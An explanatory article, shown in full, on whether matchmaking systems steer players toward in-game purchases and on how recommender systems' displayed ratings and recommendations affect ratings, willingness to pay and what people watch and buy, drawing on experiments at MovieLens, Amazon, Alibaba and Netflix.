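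A matchmaker can't give everyone higher-spending opponents, because each heavy spender can be in only one match at a time. Suppose two players each spend $10 a month and meet peers who spend the usual amount. The matchmaker then gives one of them peers who spend 50% more and the other peers who spend 50% less. The first player's spending rises to $10.29 and the other's falls to $9.53, so the total drops from $20 to $19.81. If all players respond to their peers in the same way, reassigning heavy spenders slightly reduces total spending.

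The company gains only if some people are easier to influence than others. Suppose a newcomer responds twice as strongly as the average, with an exponent of 0.14, and an experienced player doesn't respond at all. Sending the bigger spenders to the newcomer then raises the total by 2.9%, to $20.58. Jo and colleagues similarly found that simulated promotions worked better when aimed at sociable players who often meet less experienced ones. In the summary from Purdue's Daniels School, Jo describes "much stronger promotional performance" from targeting receptive users than from a broad campaign.

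A gain of a few percent would be hard to notice in one person's spending, but for a game that earns $1 billion a year, a 3% gain is $30 million. The patented method might raise spending by more than this, because it shows players an item they probably already want, whereas the South Korean estimate averages over all kinds of purchases. It might also raise spending by less, since a single arranged match is a small part of what a player sees.

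Pairing beginners with experts can also drive players away. When Activision loosened skill matching in a Call of Duty test, players in the lower 90% by skill became less likely to return. A matchmaker that sends expert snipers against beginners would create similarly lopsided matches, and the game could lose more money from players leaving than it earns from rifle sales. Making the expert a teammate would reduce this loss.

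### Losing as a reason to buy

Many players suspect that games make them lose so that they will pay to win. Some games are built around paying for an advantage. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found that 62.5% of the games in its sample used conflict between players to encourage spending. In every large online role-playing game it examined, players competed for scarce resources or powerful monsters, and leaderboards in the sample offered exclusive rewards to top players. These findings about game design don't show whether losing makes players spend.

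The best causal evidence comes from a game without opponents. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyzes a randomized experiment in a mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. Players match colored pieces to pass levels, and can pay for "extras" that make a level easier. Every 20 levels, starting at level 40, they reach a "gate", where they must wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

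In records from before the experiment, players were more likely to spend money on harder levels, but also more likely to quit. Across the first 100 levels, a level's difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with the chance that a player spent money in a round and 0.88 with the share of players who quit at that level. Harder levels may also differ in other ways, such as coming later in the game, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

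The experiment covered about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 and played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company arranged the pieces more favorably for a randomly chosen group, and most favorably for those in it who had played least. Everyone else kept the usual difficulty. The table shows results from the first day, before differences in later play could affect the difficulty each person faced.

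| Measure | Usual difficulty | Easier game | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% | +38% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.57 | 6.81 | +22% |
| Chance of using an extra in a round | 2.29% | 2.04% | −11% |
| Chance of spending money in a round | 0.13% | 0.13% | None detected |
| Rounds with a money purchase, per 1,000 people | 5.7 | 6.9 | +21% |
| Chance of spending money at a gate | 0.105% | 0.124% | +18% |

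People who won more needed and used fewer extras per round, so in that narrow sense failure does lead people to seek help. But the people who won more also played more rounds, and those who reached a gate were more likely to pay to get past it. Total spending therefore rose on the first day, although the company had expected it to fall. The result for gates is less certain than the others, because the easier game may have changed which people were at a gate as well as how willing they were to pay.

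Over the next 30 days, people with the easier game played on about one more day and completed about ten more rounds. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that they brought in an extra 7 or 8 cents each, about four-fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. This is a rough calculation based on average prices. (The paper gives advertising revenue as 1.4 cents per round, but its inputs, $7 per thousand ads and one ad every five rounds, imply 0.14 cents, which is also the figure that fits the total.)

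Revenue rose when the company relieved players' frustration by making the game easier, which suggests that frustration was not a good source of revenue. The most frustrated players weren't the main source of the gain. People who had failed their current level many times increased their playing more than others did, but the effect on their spending was no stronger than average, except at gates. For players who had bought something before level 20, the extra revenue was more than twice the average, and 94% of it came from purchases.

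These results suggest that arranging defeats is a poor way to sell items, but they come from a puzzle game, which differs from a match between players. Losing to a person may hurt more than failing a puzzle, and it may make a rival's equipment look more attractive. Making a puzzle easier also doesn't affect other players, whereas a matchmaker that gives one player a win must give another a loss. The experiment never made the game harder than usual, and it included only people who were already playing little. Devoted players might tolerate more losses before quitting.

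In the puzzle-game experiment, people at the usual difficulty played 18% fewer rounds than those with the easier game. If arranged losses reduced the number of matches by as much, purchases per match would have to rise by 22% to keep revenue the same. In the experiment, the usual difficulty produced no detectable rise in real-money purchases per round compared with the easier game.

### The purchase treadmill

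Fair matchmaking might encourage repeated purchases even if nobody arranges for players to lose. This is an inference from the Elo formula, not a finding from purchase records.

Suppose a player wins half of all matches and then buys a weapon that adds as much strength as 100 Elo points of skill. The player's rating hasn't changed yet, so the matchmaker keeps choosing the same kind of opponent. The chance of winning becomes

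E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 1 / 1.562 ≈ 0.64

The player now wins 64% of matches, and their rating starts to rise. With K = 20, each win against an opponent with the same rating adds 10 points and each loss takes away 10. As the rating rises, the opponents get stronger, and the expected win rate falls to about 57% after 25 matches, 53% after 50 and 51% after 100. Once the rating has gone up by 100 points, it fully reflects the new weapon, and the player wins half of matches again.

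To gain 100 points at 10 points a match, the player needs ten more wins than losses, which is five more wins than an even record would give. The weapon therefore gives its owner about five extra wins in total, however long they keep playing. If K is 40, the rating adjusts twice as fast and the weapon gives only about two and a half extra wins.

The opposite can happen to a player who doesn't buy the weapon. If all the opponents at that player's rating buy it before the ratings adjust, the player's win rate drops to 36%. It returns to 50% as the player's rating falls, but by then the player has won about five fewer games than they otherwise would have. Buying the weapon too would prevent those losses but wouldn't give the player an advantage.

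A buyer who enjoyed the winning streak may want another weapon when it ends, and that weapon will bring another temporary streak. But a buyer could instead conclude that weapons don't help for long and stop buying them. Others may be satisfied because their rating stays 100 points higher, even though their win rate falls back.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor the treadmill. In the puzzle experiment, people were more willing to pay at gates when they had been making progress, which suggests a second purchase is most likely during the winning streak, not after it. Jo and colleagues found no sign that rivalry drives purchases. A direct test would check whether people tend to buy again as their win rate returns to 50%, and whether this happens only with items that add strength. Items that change only a player's appearance don't affect the win rate, so they shouldn't produce the pattern.

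Selling strength in a game with equal-skill matchmaking creates a treadmill, in which buyers win more, face stronger opponents as their ratings rise, and have to buy again to keep their advantage. A clear treadmill in the data therefore wouldn't show that a company had planned it. A company could remove it by adding 100 points to the buyer's rating at purchase. The buyer would then face stronger opponents at once and gain no extra wins, which would also remove much of the reason to buy.

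### What outsiders can tell about deployed matchmakers

Players often cite Activision's patent to explain matches they dislike. *This matchmaker*, a post on the official forum of Blizzard, Activision's sister company, comments on the game's matchmaking by quoting the passage about showing experts' items to beginners. The quotation shows that the idea exists, but not that the game uses it. Some readers who commented on Kotaku's article took the company's denial to mean "not yet", while others thought that Activision might hold the patent to keep competitors from using the method.

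Activision's 2017 statement covers only one patented system up to that date, so it doesn't show what later games do. In 2024, the company listed location, skill and controller type, but not purchases, as the factors Call of Duty uses to rank possible opponents. Both accounts come from Activision, which has an interest in whether people think purchases affect matchmaking, and players can't inspect the running code to check them.

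They can still look for some traces. In the rifle example, two of eight maps suit the rifle, so a random rotation should produce one of them 25% of the time, whether or not a player has just bought it. If the matchmaker raised the share to 35% for new buyers, a buyer who recorded about 160 matches would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A rising win rate after a purchase would be much weaker evidence, because a stronger weapon raises the win rate even under fair matchmaking.

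Chance also produces many false alarms. If a million people ran the map test on a random rotation, about 25,000 would find significantly too many favorable maps. Those people are the most likely to post their results, so a collection of suspicious match histories is weak evidence unless the players decided what to count before they began and also reported results that showed nothing unusual.

The patent's main method, which chooses players rather than maps, would be harder to detect. A beginner can see that an expert opponent has an attractive rifle but can't see who else was waiting, and the expert may have been the best match available. Researchers could create two sets of accounts with the same skill rating, region and playing times, and have only one set show an interest in sniping. If 40% of that set's matches included a rifle owner, compared with 30% of the other set's, researchers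 would need about 360 matches in each set for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even then, a difference wouldn't prove that the matchmaker was designed to sell rifles. It might use the roles people prefer to build balanced teams, which could also change how often a would-be sniper meets other snipers. The company could find out whether its matchmaking affects sales by switching off any use of item data for a random half of its players and comparing purchases. To learn why the company uses those data, an outsider would need internal records, such as the objective its engineers set and the results they used to decide whether to keep the system.

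## How recommendations shift ratings and willingness to pay

Many recommender systems try to help people choose by displaying a predicted rating next to each item, such as the number of stars the user would probably give a film. When researchers altered these predictions or made them up, people's own ratings moved toward the displayed number, and the prices they were willing to pay rose and fell with it.

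### Anchoring, trust and familiarity

A displayed number can influence a judgment through anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to end up close to a number they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The number on the wheel influenced their answers, although it had nothing to do with the question. Ratings could be at least as easy to influence, because they have no correct answer to check. Someone rating a comedy has to turn a vague impression into a number of stars, and can easily start from a displayed 4.5.

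People may also trust the system as a judge of their taste. A service that has predicted someone's ratings well for years could easily be right about a film they haven't seen. If they watch the film and dislike it, they might even doubt their own reaction and decide they were too tired to enjoy it. If trust explains the effect, people should pay less attention to a system they consider unreliable, whereas the source should make no difference if only the number matters.

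Repeated contact with something makes people like it more, which is known as the exposure effect. A recommender that keeps showing the same singer might therefore increase the singer's appeal without providing new information, such as a rating. *SimUSER* (2025) looked for this effect in 50 users simulated by a language model, who were recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate films in those genres higher and films in very different genres lower. This is weak evidence about people, because the language model may have learned about the exposure effect from its training data.

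*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, measured the effects of exposure and recommendation separately. It found that exposure to a film made people more likely to watch it, and that recommending the film increased the chance further. This doesn't establish that exposure changes taste, because people can become more likely to watch a film without liking it more.

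### Experiments with altered predictions

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked MovieLens members to rate films they had already rated. When the site showed no prediction, members mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When it showed a "prediction" one star above or below a member's original rating, the new rating tended to shift toward it. According to *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release about the study, some members switched from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. In a second experiment, members rated films for the first time, and their ratings again moved toward the prediction, whether or not the researchers had altered it.

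Members noticed that something was wrong and were less satisfied with the altered predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the study's leaders, concluded that a system that lies gains influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. The dissatisfaction fits that conclusion but doesn't show how long people would keep using such a system.

Another possible explanation for the re-rating results is that members had forgotten how much they liked a film and relied on the prediction instead. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by asking for ratings right after people had watched or read something new. They had published detailed figures in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

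In the first experiment, 206 people watched a television comedy they had never seen and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them saw a score, either before or after the episode, and were told that a recommender system had predicted it for them. In fact, the researchers had randomly assigned each of these people a score of 1.5 or 4.5. Some people read that the system was still in early development and that its prediction was tentative. A control group saw no score and gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

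The second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommender system. For each person, it picked a show they hadn't seen and predicted their rating, which the researchers then raised by 1.5 stars, lowered by 1.5 stars or left alone. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each person saw accurate predictions for some jokes and altered predictions for others. The table compares the ratings people gave after seeing high and low scores, which were three stars apart in every row.

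| Item and displayed score | People compared | Difference in average rating (stars) | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, score before viewing | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy, score after viewing | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy, tentative score before viewing | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Recommended show, altered prediction | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 61 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

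Scores shown after the episode couldn't have changed how much people enjoyed watching it, yet they influenced ratings about as much as scores shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the scores affect people as they decide on their rating. With only about 60 people in each comparison, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate extra effect of seeing a score beforehand on enjoyment.

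The tentative score had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues take this as evidence that trust matters and that anchoring on numbers can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The trusted and tentative scores differed in their effects by 0.45 stars, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.35, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. (The workshop paper also gives the effect of the tentative score as 0.16 standard deviations, while its group averages imply about 0.27.)

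In the joke experiment, the researchers raised or lowered predicted ratings by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. People's own ratings moved roughly in proportion, by about a third of a star for each star of change, so even small errors have a small effect. Some people were much easier to influence than others. The correlation between the changes and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, although each person rated so few jokes that chance could explain the negative values.

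In the experiment with recommended shows, people who saw an accurate prediction gave almost the same ratings on average, relative to the system's prediction, as people who saw none. Anchoring would produce this result, since a prediction that is right on average pulls ratings up about as often as down.

### Random scores and the price of a song

Ratings cost nothing to give, so the same group next studied how much people would pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which students said how much they would pay for digital songs. The group's article for managers, reposted as *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences* (2018), reports a total of 169 students and gives the effects as percentages.

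In the first experiment, each song came with a score between one and five stars. The researchers had chosen the score at random, but the students believed the system had worked it out from their past ratings. Students could listen to a 30-second sample. Each additional star raised the price they would pay by 12% to 17% on average. The second experiment used real predictions with random errors of up to 1.5 stars, and an upward error of one star raised the price by 10% to 13%.

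People who haven't heard a song have good reason to rely on a prediction, so the third experiment required students to listen to a sample of every song before naming a price. The scores were random again, and each additional star still raised the price students named by 8% to 12%. At that rate, a student who would pay 50 cents for a song with one star would pay between 68 and 79 cents if it had five.

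Listening seems to reduce the effect by about a third, although this comparison is rough because it is between separate experiments. The reduction suggests that some of the effect came from students who used the score in place of their own impression. Students who hear a 30-second sample still can't be sure whether the rest of the song is good or whether they will be tired of it in a week.

Regressions in the paper's online appendix estimate the effects of both the false score and the system's real prediction of the student's taste. In the first experiment, one extra star in the false score had 41% to 57% as much effect as one extra star in the real prediction, depending on the form of the regression. After mandatory listening, the figure was 16% to 24%. So students' own tastes mattered more than the false score, particularly once they had heard the music. These percentages probably overstate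 the false score's importance, because the real predictions were off by about 0.8 stars and were therefore an imprecise measure of taste.

The appendix also shows no sign that the scores had less influence as students worked through the list in the third experiment. If students had noticed that the scores were random, later scores should have had less effect than earlier ones. MovieLens members did notice altered predictions, but many had used the site's real predictions before and so had more to compare them with.

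Even systems designed to predict ratings accurately make errors large enough to matter. The best entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, were wrong by about 0.8 stars on average. If the song results carry over, an error of that size would change what a person is willing to pay by 6% to 9%. A shop could also inflate its scores on purpose, which would raise sales for as long as customers believed them. The experiments show this could work, but they give no evidence that any shop does it.

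### Telling a changed report from a changed valuation

A person who sees a system's score of 4.5 and then gives a film four stars may have come to like the film more, or may privately think it deserves three stars and have moved their rating toward the system's score. A good experiment can separate these possibilities by making people's answers affect what they pay, letting them try the item themselves, and asking again when the score is no longer shown.

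Economists use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to give people a financial reason to report truthfully what they would pay. The participant names the highest price they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a song is worth 60 cents to a participant. If they name 80 cents to agree with a high score, they may have to pay 70 cents for it. If they name 40 cents, they may miss a chance to buy it for 50, so their best choice is to name 60.

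A binding price discourages people from agreeing with the system out of politeness, but a student who trusts a false score may still sincerely expect to enjoy the song and pay more for it. Experience of the item therefore matters too. In another experiment, people bought songs with real money after having plenty of time to explore them. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no influence on what they bought. When the researchers made exploring slightly harder, some songs began to sell much better than others, which suggests that people use such signals as a shortcut when judging for themselves takes effort. This result doesn't directly contradict the song-pricing experiments, because a signal of popularity may have less influence than a score presented as a prediction of one's own taste.

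The experiments collected ratings and prices in a single session, so it is unclear whether recommendations cause a lasting shift in preferences or only a temporary influence on the answer. Using a binding price or a sample does not resolve this. In the television experiments, the effect was still present when people who saw the score before the episode gave their rating at least 20 minutes later. The main gap in this evidence is the lack of tests over longer intervals.

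*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people on two rating sites, MovieLens and WikiLens, tended to give a high rating after a high one and a low rating after a low one. This influence faded with the logarithm of the number of ratings in between, quickly at first and then more slowly. This is only indirect evidence about recommendations, because the anchor was a person's own previous rating, and a system's prediction of their taste might be more memorable.

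A direct test would randomly assign scores to songs, let participants listen to each song in full, and ask them for binding prices a month later with the scores hidden. Some participants should not name a price before then, because those who have already named one may remember it. If participants still offered more for high-scoring songs, the scores would have had a lasting effect on how much they valued the songs, although the researchers would also need to check whether participants remembered the scores.

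Such a test would have to be large. The comedy experiment had about 30 people in each group and found an effect of 0.71 standard deviations. If a quarter of that effect remained after a month, researchers would need about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Newer systems and written recommendations

Better algorithms don't remove the influence of a displayed score. The researchers in the comedy experiment made up the scores without using an algorithm, so the result depends on how people react to a number and what they believe about its source. A more accurate system makes smaller errors, but people may also trust it more.

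Greater trust in a recommender can offset the benefit of greater accuracy. In the comedy experiment, ratings moved by 0.23 stars for each one-star change in the displayed rating when the system sounded reliable, and by 0.08 when it sounded tentative. If those figures are right, a trusted system with an error of 0.4 stars would distort a rating by about 0.09 stars, slightly more than the 0.07 or so from a distrusted system with an error of 0.8.

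Many current feeds show no predicted rating, which removes the numerical anchor. Other systems add a written reason for each recommendation. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) asked 129 people in the United States which of three recommended films they would want to watch, and found that biased explanations shifted their choices. The size of the effect is uncertain because explanations meant to be neutral also seemed to affect choices. The study measured which film people picked, which can change without a change in how much they value either film.

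Language models can write a different recommendation for every user, which makes their influence harder to study than that of a star score. A recommendation might persuade someone by stating a relevant fact, leaving out an unwelcome one, or sounding enthusiastic. To isolate the effect of enthusiasm, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only the tone. It would also need a condition with no recommendation, and would have to measure people's ratings or how much they would pay after they had tried the item. The star experiments make it plausible that a confident text could influence valuations, but we can't predict the size of the effect from them.

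Following a displayed score can also be sensible. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) models shoppers who see average ratings before choosing between two products or buying neither. If shoppers have the same tastes, ratings help them choose the better product and discourage them from buying when quality is low. If tastes differ, an average that favors one product also attracts people who would be happier with the other, so ratings can make shoppers better or worse off. Of the remedies tested in the 2025 version of the paper, personalized recommendations restored the lost welfare but introduced a new distortion because the algorithm learned from selective data.

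### Contaminated ratings

Recommender systems that learn from ratings have a related problem, even when everyone rates the items they use. If the displayed prediction influences a user's rating, that rating partly reflects the system's own prediction, but the system uses it as new information about the user.

A simple model shows what this does. Let t be the rating that a person would give without seeing a score, p the displayed prediction, and k the strength of the pull. The person then gives the rating

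r = t + k × (p − t)

With k = 0.35, the value from the joke experiment, someone who would have given a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4 gives it 3.35. Developers usually judge a system by the difference between its predictions and the ratings that people go on to give. In this model, that difference is

r − p = (1 − k) × (t − p)

so the system looks more accurate than it is. A true error of 0.8 stars appears as 0.52 stars if k is 0.35, and as 0.66 if k is 0.17, the value for recommended television shows. A developer could even mistake a stronger pull for a better algorithm, for example after a redesign that makes the predicted score more prominent.

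Manipulation also becomes more effective. Suppose a film company posts enough fake reviews to raise a film's predicted rating from 3 to 4 stars. Real viewers who would have given it 3 stars now give it 3.35 on average. Because these ratings are genuine, removing the fake reviews undoes only part of the damage. The press release on the MovieLens study similarly warns that recommender systems will take longer than expected to correct themselves.

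In the simple model, however, the error from anchoring alone shrinks with each round. The group's managers' article instead compares contaminated feedback to the squeal of a microphone too close to a speaker, which grows louder each time around. In the model, a new system trained only on the contaminated ratings would predict 3.35 for the film, and viewers who saw that prediction would rate it about 3.12. The error keeps fading as long as k is below 1 and people keep rating the film, though it fades more slowly if the new system also learns from the old ratings.

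Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays of predicted ratings reduced the bias, though none removed it. A more reliable fix is to hide the prediction until the user has rated the item. A company that wants to keep its predictions visible could hide them for a random sample of ratings and use those ratings to estimate k.

Hiding the score doesn't correct for who sees an item. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found in data from a platform that randomness in personalization significantly influenced estimates of item quality. Selection also makes underrating harder to correct than overrating. If a system overrates a film, people watch it and their ratings gradually bring the prediction down, but few people see a film it underrates, so the system may never collect the ratings that would show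 its mistake.

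## How much recommendations change what people watch and buy

Companies often judge a recommender system by the sales or views that begin with a click on a recommendation. Those clicks are easy to count, but some of the people who click would have bought or watched the same thing anyway. To find the effect of a recommendation, researchers compare what people did with what they would have done without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so experimenters estimate it from similar people who were randomly assigned not to get the recommendation.

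Suppose a shop recommends a certain kettle to 1,000 randomly chosen visitors and shows another 1,000 the same page without the recommendation.

| Purchases per 1,000 visitors | With recommendation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended kettle | 50 | 38 | +12 |
| Other kettles | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| All kettles | 70 | 66 | +4 |

The recommendation added only 12 sales of this kettle, although a simple count would credit it with 45 if 45 of the 50 buyers clicked on the recommendation. Eight of the 12 were redirected demand, since sales of other kettles fell by eight. The other four were added demand, at least for this shop on this day, though those buyers might otherwise have bought a kettle elsewhere or a month later. These numbers don't measure whether anyone's taste changed.

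### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Someone who wants gloves may well want a hat too, and could have searched for one. This overlap is common because Amazon recommends products that the same customers tend to buy. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish causal clicks, which wouldn't have happened without the recommendation, from convenience clicks, which only save the shopper a search.

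The researchers had no experiment, so they looked for natural events that resembled one. In the browsing records of 2.1 million people from September 2013 to May 2014, they found product pages whose traffic suddenly rose to at least five times its usual level. They kept about 4,300 of these surges, in which the number of people who reached the recommended products directly, for example by searching, stayed roughly constant. This suggests that interest in those products hadn't changed. A surge caused by a novelist's television appearance would be excluded if viewers also searched for the novelist's other books.

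The surges reveal how many clicks a recommendation causes:

causal click rate = extra clicks on recommendations / extra visits to the page

Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. During a surge it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visitors made 30 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate, the recommendations cause three of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other nine are convenience clicks.

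The real figures were similar. The causal click rate was about 3%, and at most about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal, so at least 75% would probably have happened anyway. This estimate depends on surge visitors responding to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. If many of them were curious about only one product, they would click less on other products, and the method would understate the recommender's effect on ordinary shoppers.

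In an experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite, a Latin American shopping site randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users over a month. The recommendations again had a modest effect, raising page views per user by 5% to 9%. Recommenders usually account for 10% to 30% of a site's activity when measured by simple click counts.

The Latin American result shows added browsing. The Amazon result shows extra visits to particular pages, but shoppers might otherwise have visited other pages, so the result can't separate added demand from redirected demand. Neither result measures taste, and the Amazon records didn't include purchases.

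### Removing personal data from Alibaba's homepage

In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tracked both clicks and purchases in an experiment with Alibaba, which runs China's largest online shopping platform. On one day in the summer of 2019, they randomly divided 555,800 customers who visited the homepage into two groups. One group got the usual recommendations, based on personal data such as age, past browsing and purchases. For the other group, the same algorithm had no personal data and recommended popular products instead.

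Customers in the second group clicked on 1.1% of the recommended products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the first, and they spent 81% less through homepage recommendations. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works, the range of recommended products shrank from 4 million to about 280,000, and just 1,000 products took up 90% of the places. Homepage sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones. (The summary in USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% drop.)

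These figures cover only one part of the app. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how the same customers used the search bar. The table scales the paper's results so that the group with the usual recommendations spends 100 yuan in total.

| Where the purchase came from | With personal data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage recommendations | 13 | 2 |
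| Search | 87 | 93 |
| Total | 100 | 95 |

Homepage sales fell by 81%, but search made up for about half of the loss, so overall sales fell by about 5%. That 5% is uncertain because the amounts people spend vary so much. If the errors in the homepage and search estimates are independent, the 95% range for the total runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1%. The drop in the number of orders is clearer, at about 9% across both channels, well beyond what chance would explain.

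The experiment provides evidence of both kinds of demand. Some customers who didn't find what they wanted on the homepage searched for it, or for something else, and others bought nothing that day. A homepage based on personal data therefore led to more orders than one showing popular products. But the experiment lasted only one day, so some of the customers who bought nothing may have ordered later or from another shop.

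The homepage change also prompted some new searches. Without personal data, the algorithm much more often recommended items that suit almost anyone, such as pillows and garbage bags. Customers saw more than four times as many furniture and grocery products on the homepage, and looked at 26% more of them through search. That is about one extra product in search for every 13 extra on the homepage.

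Customers whose past clicks showed less interest in these categories also looked at 30% more products from them in search. A general move from the homepage to the search bar doesn't explain this, because customers didn't search more in other categories they had little interest in. People who searched for furniture or groceries also used more general terms, as if they had a type of product in mind but hadn't yet chosen a specific product.

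Yuan and colleagues call this demand formation and link it to earlier findings that recommendations influence preferences. Their result is better evidence that recommendations create demand than that they change tastes, since a customer who sees garbage bags may just remember that they have run out.

Newer evidence from an online retailer also suggests that recommendations work partly by helping people find things. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2024) reports a field experiment in which recommendations helped shoppers more in categories where prices varied widely or tastes differed a lot. One would expect this if recommendations lead people to lower prices and better-fitting products. Shoppers who had recommendations also used the site's other search tools less. These results mostly show redirected demand, some of which benefits shoppers by helping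 them find a suitable product for less money and in less time.

### How Netflix separates taste from recommendation

Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each film or series, so researchers there study viewing rather than purchases. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* uses a model in which each user watches one title a day or none. In outline, the appeal of title j to user i is

u_ij = A_i · B_j + b × R_ij + ε_ij

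A_i is a list of numbers representing the user's current tastes, and B_j is a matching list for the title, so their product is large when the two fit well. R_ij is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to the user and 0 if it doesn't, b is the boost from a recommendation, and ε_ij represents chance. The full model has separate boosts for four areas of the page. The user picks the most appealing option, which may be to watch nothing.

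Netflix recommends titles to people who probably like them already, so it is hard to tell how much of their viewing is due to the recommendation and how much to their taste. To separate the two, researchers used a model that relies on the random variation Netflix adds to its recommendations in order to explore. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about 2 million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles.

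The researchers then tested the model in a separate five-week experiment. Netflix assigned about a million users to each of eight groups, and in each group it recommended one category more often, such as unscripted shows or films. The page has limited room, so other titles appeared less often. A control group kept the usual mix.

The researchers used the results to calculate diversion ratios, which measure where the extra viewing of a promoted category comes from. For any other option k,

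diversion from k = −(change in choices of k) / (change in choices of the promoted category)

Suppose Netflix promotes documentaries, and for every 1,000 users there are 10 more documentary plays, 7 fewer drama plays and 3 fewer cases of watching nothing. The diversion ratio is 0.7 for dramas and 0.3 for watching nothing, which means 70% of the extra documentary plays replace drama plays and 30% are additional viewing.

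Viewing shifted when Netflix showed titles more or less often, and the model predicted these shifts fairly well. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86, and the predictions explained 73% of the variation. The study does not report how many plays moved in each group.

The model let the researchers simulate other ways of choosing recommendations. Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. The index is 0.5 if two titles each have half of all viewing, and 0.82 if one has 90% and the other has 10%.

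| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization, a personalized method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

These simulations suggest that good recommendations add viewing. Poor recommendations could reduce viewing more in practice than in the simulations, because users would probably come to trust them less, which the model doesn't account for. The simulations also compare recommendations with other recommendations, not with having none. Almost all the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, though the experiment could have shown that the model was wrong.

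### Exposure and good targeting

People who get a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who doesn't. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* divides this gap into three parts. To see what they mean, take a title that an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching on a given day without a recommendation. In the model, recommending a typical title to an average user roughly triples that chance, to 0.3%. The study's percentages then imply the following breakdown:

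| Part of the gap | Share | Percentage points in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: the chosen users were already more likely to watch | 51.3% | 1.5 |
| Exposure: the effect a recommendation has on an average user | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Targeting: the additional effect it has on the chosen users | 41.9% | 1.2 |

When Netflix recommends a title to the users it selects, they have a 3.0% chance of watching it, compared with 1.6% without the recommendation. The recommendation therefore nearly doubles viewing among these users, but slightly more than half of that viewing would have happened anyway. At least three-quarters of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would also have happened anyway, though the two studies differ too much in product, period and method for a close comparison.

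Targeting accounts for 86% of the recommendation's effect and exposure for 14%. Selection is excluded because the recommendation doesn't cause it. Showing a title to people at random therefore achieves much less than showing it to people who are likely to respond. Moderately popular titles gain the most from targeting, because hits appeal to nearly everyone and the audience for the most obscure titles may be too small to find.

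Recommendations can change a single title's audience much more than they change total viewing. When Netflix recommends a title, the title's audience nearly doubles among the users Netflix chooses to show it to, but replacing all recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16%. This suggests that much of a recommended title's gain is viewing that would otherwise have gone to other titles.

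### Whether better recommendations favor hits

A recommender that learns from past viewing has the most data about hits and may keep recommending them. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements to Netflix's system strengthen or weaken this tendency. Their experiment covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every update Netflix released during the test. The updates changed how the system learned from existing data, and none was designed to promote more popular or less popular titles.

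The updates shifted recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles. Most of the gain went to the next 45%, and the less popular half of the catalog was almost unaffected. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. Viewing may have changed less because people can still search for a hit or continue a series they have started.

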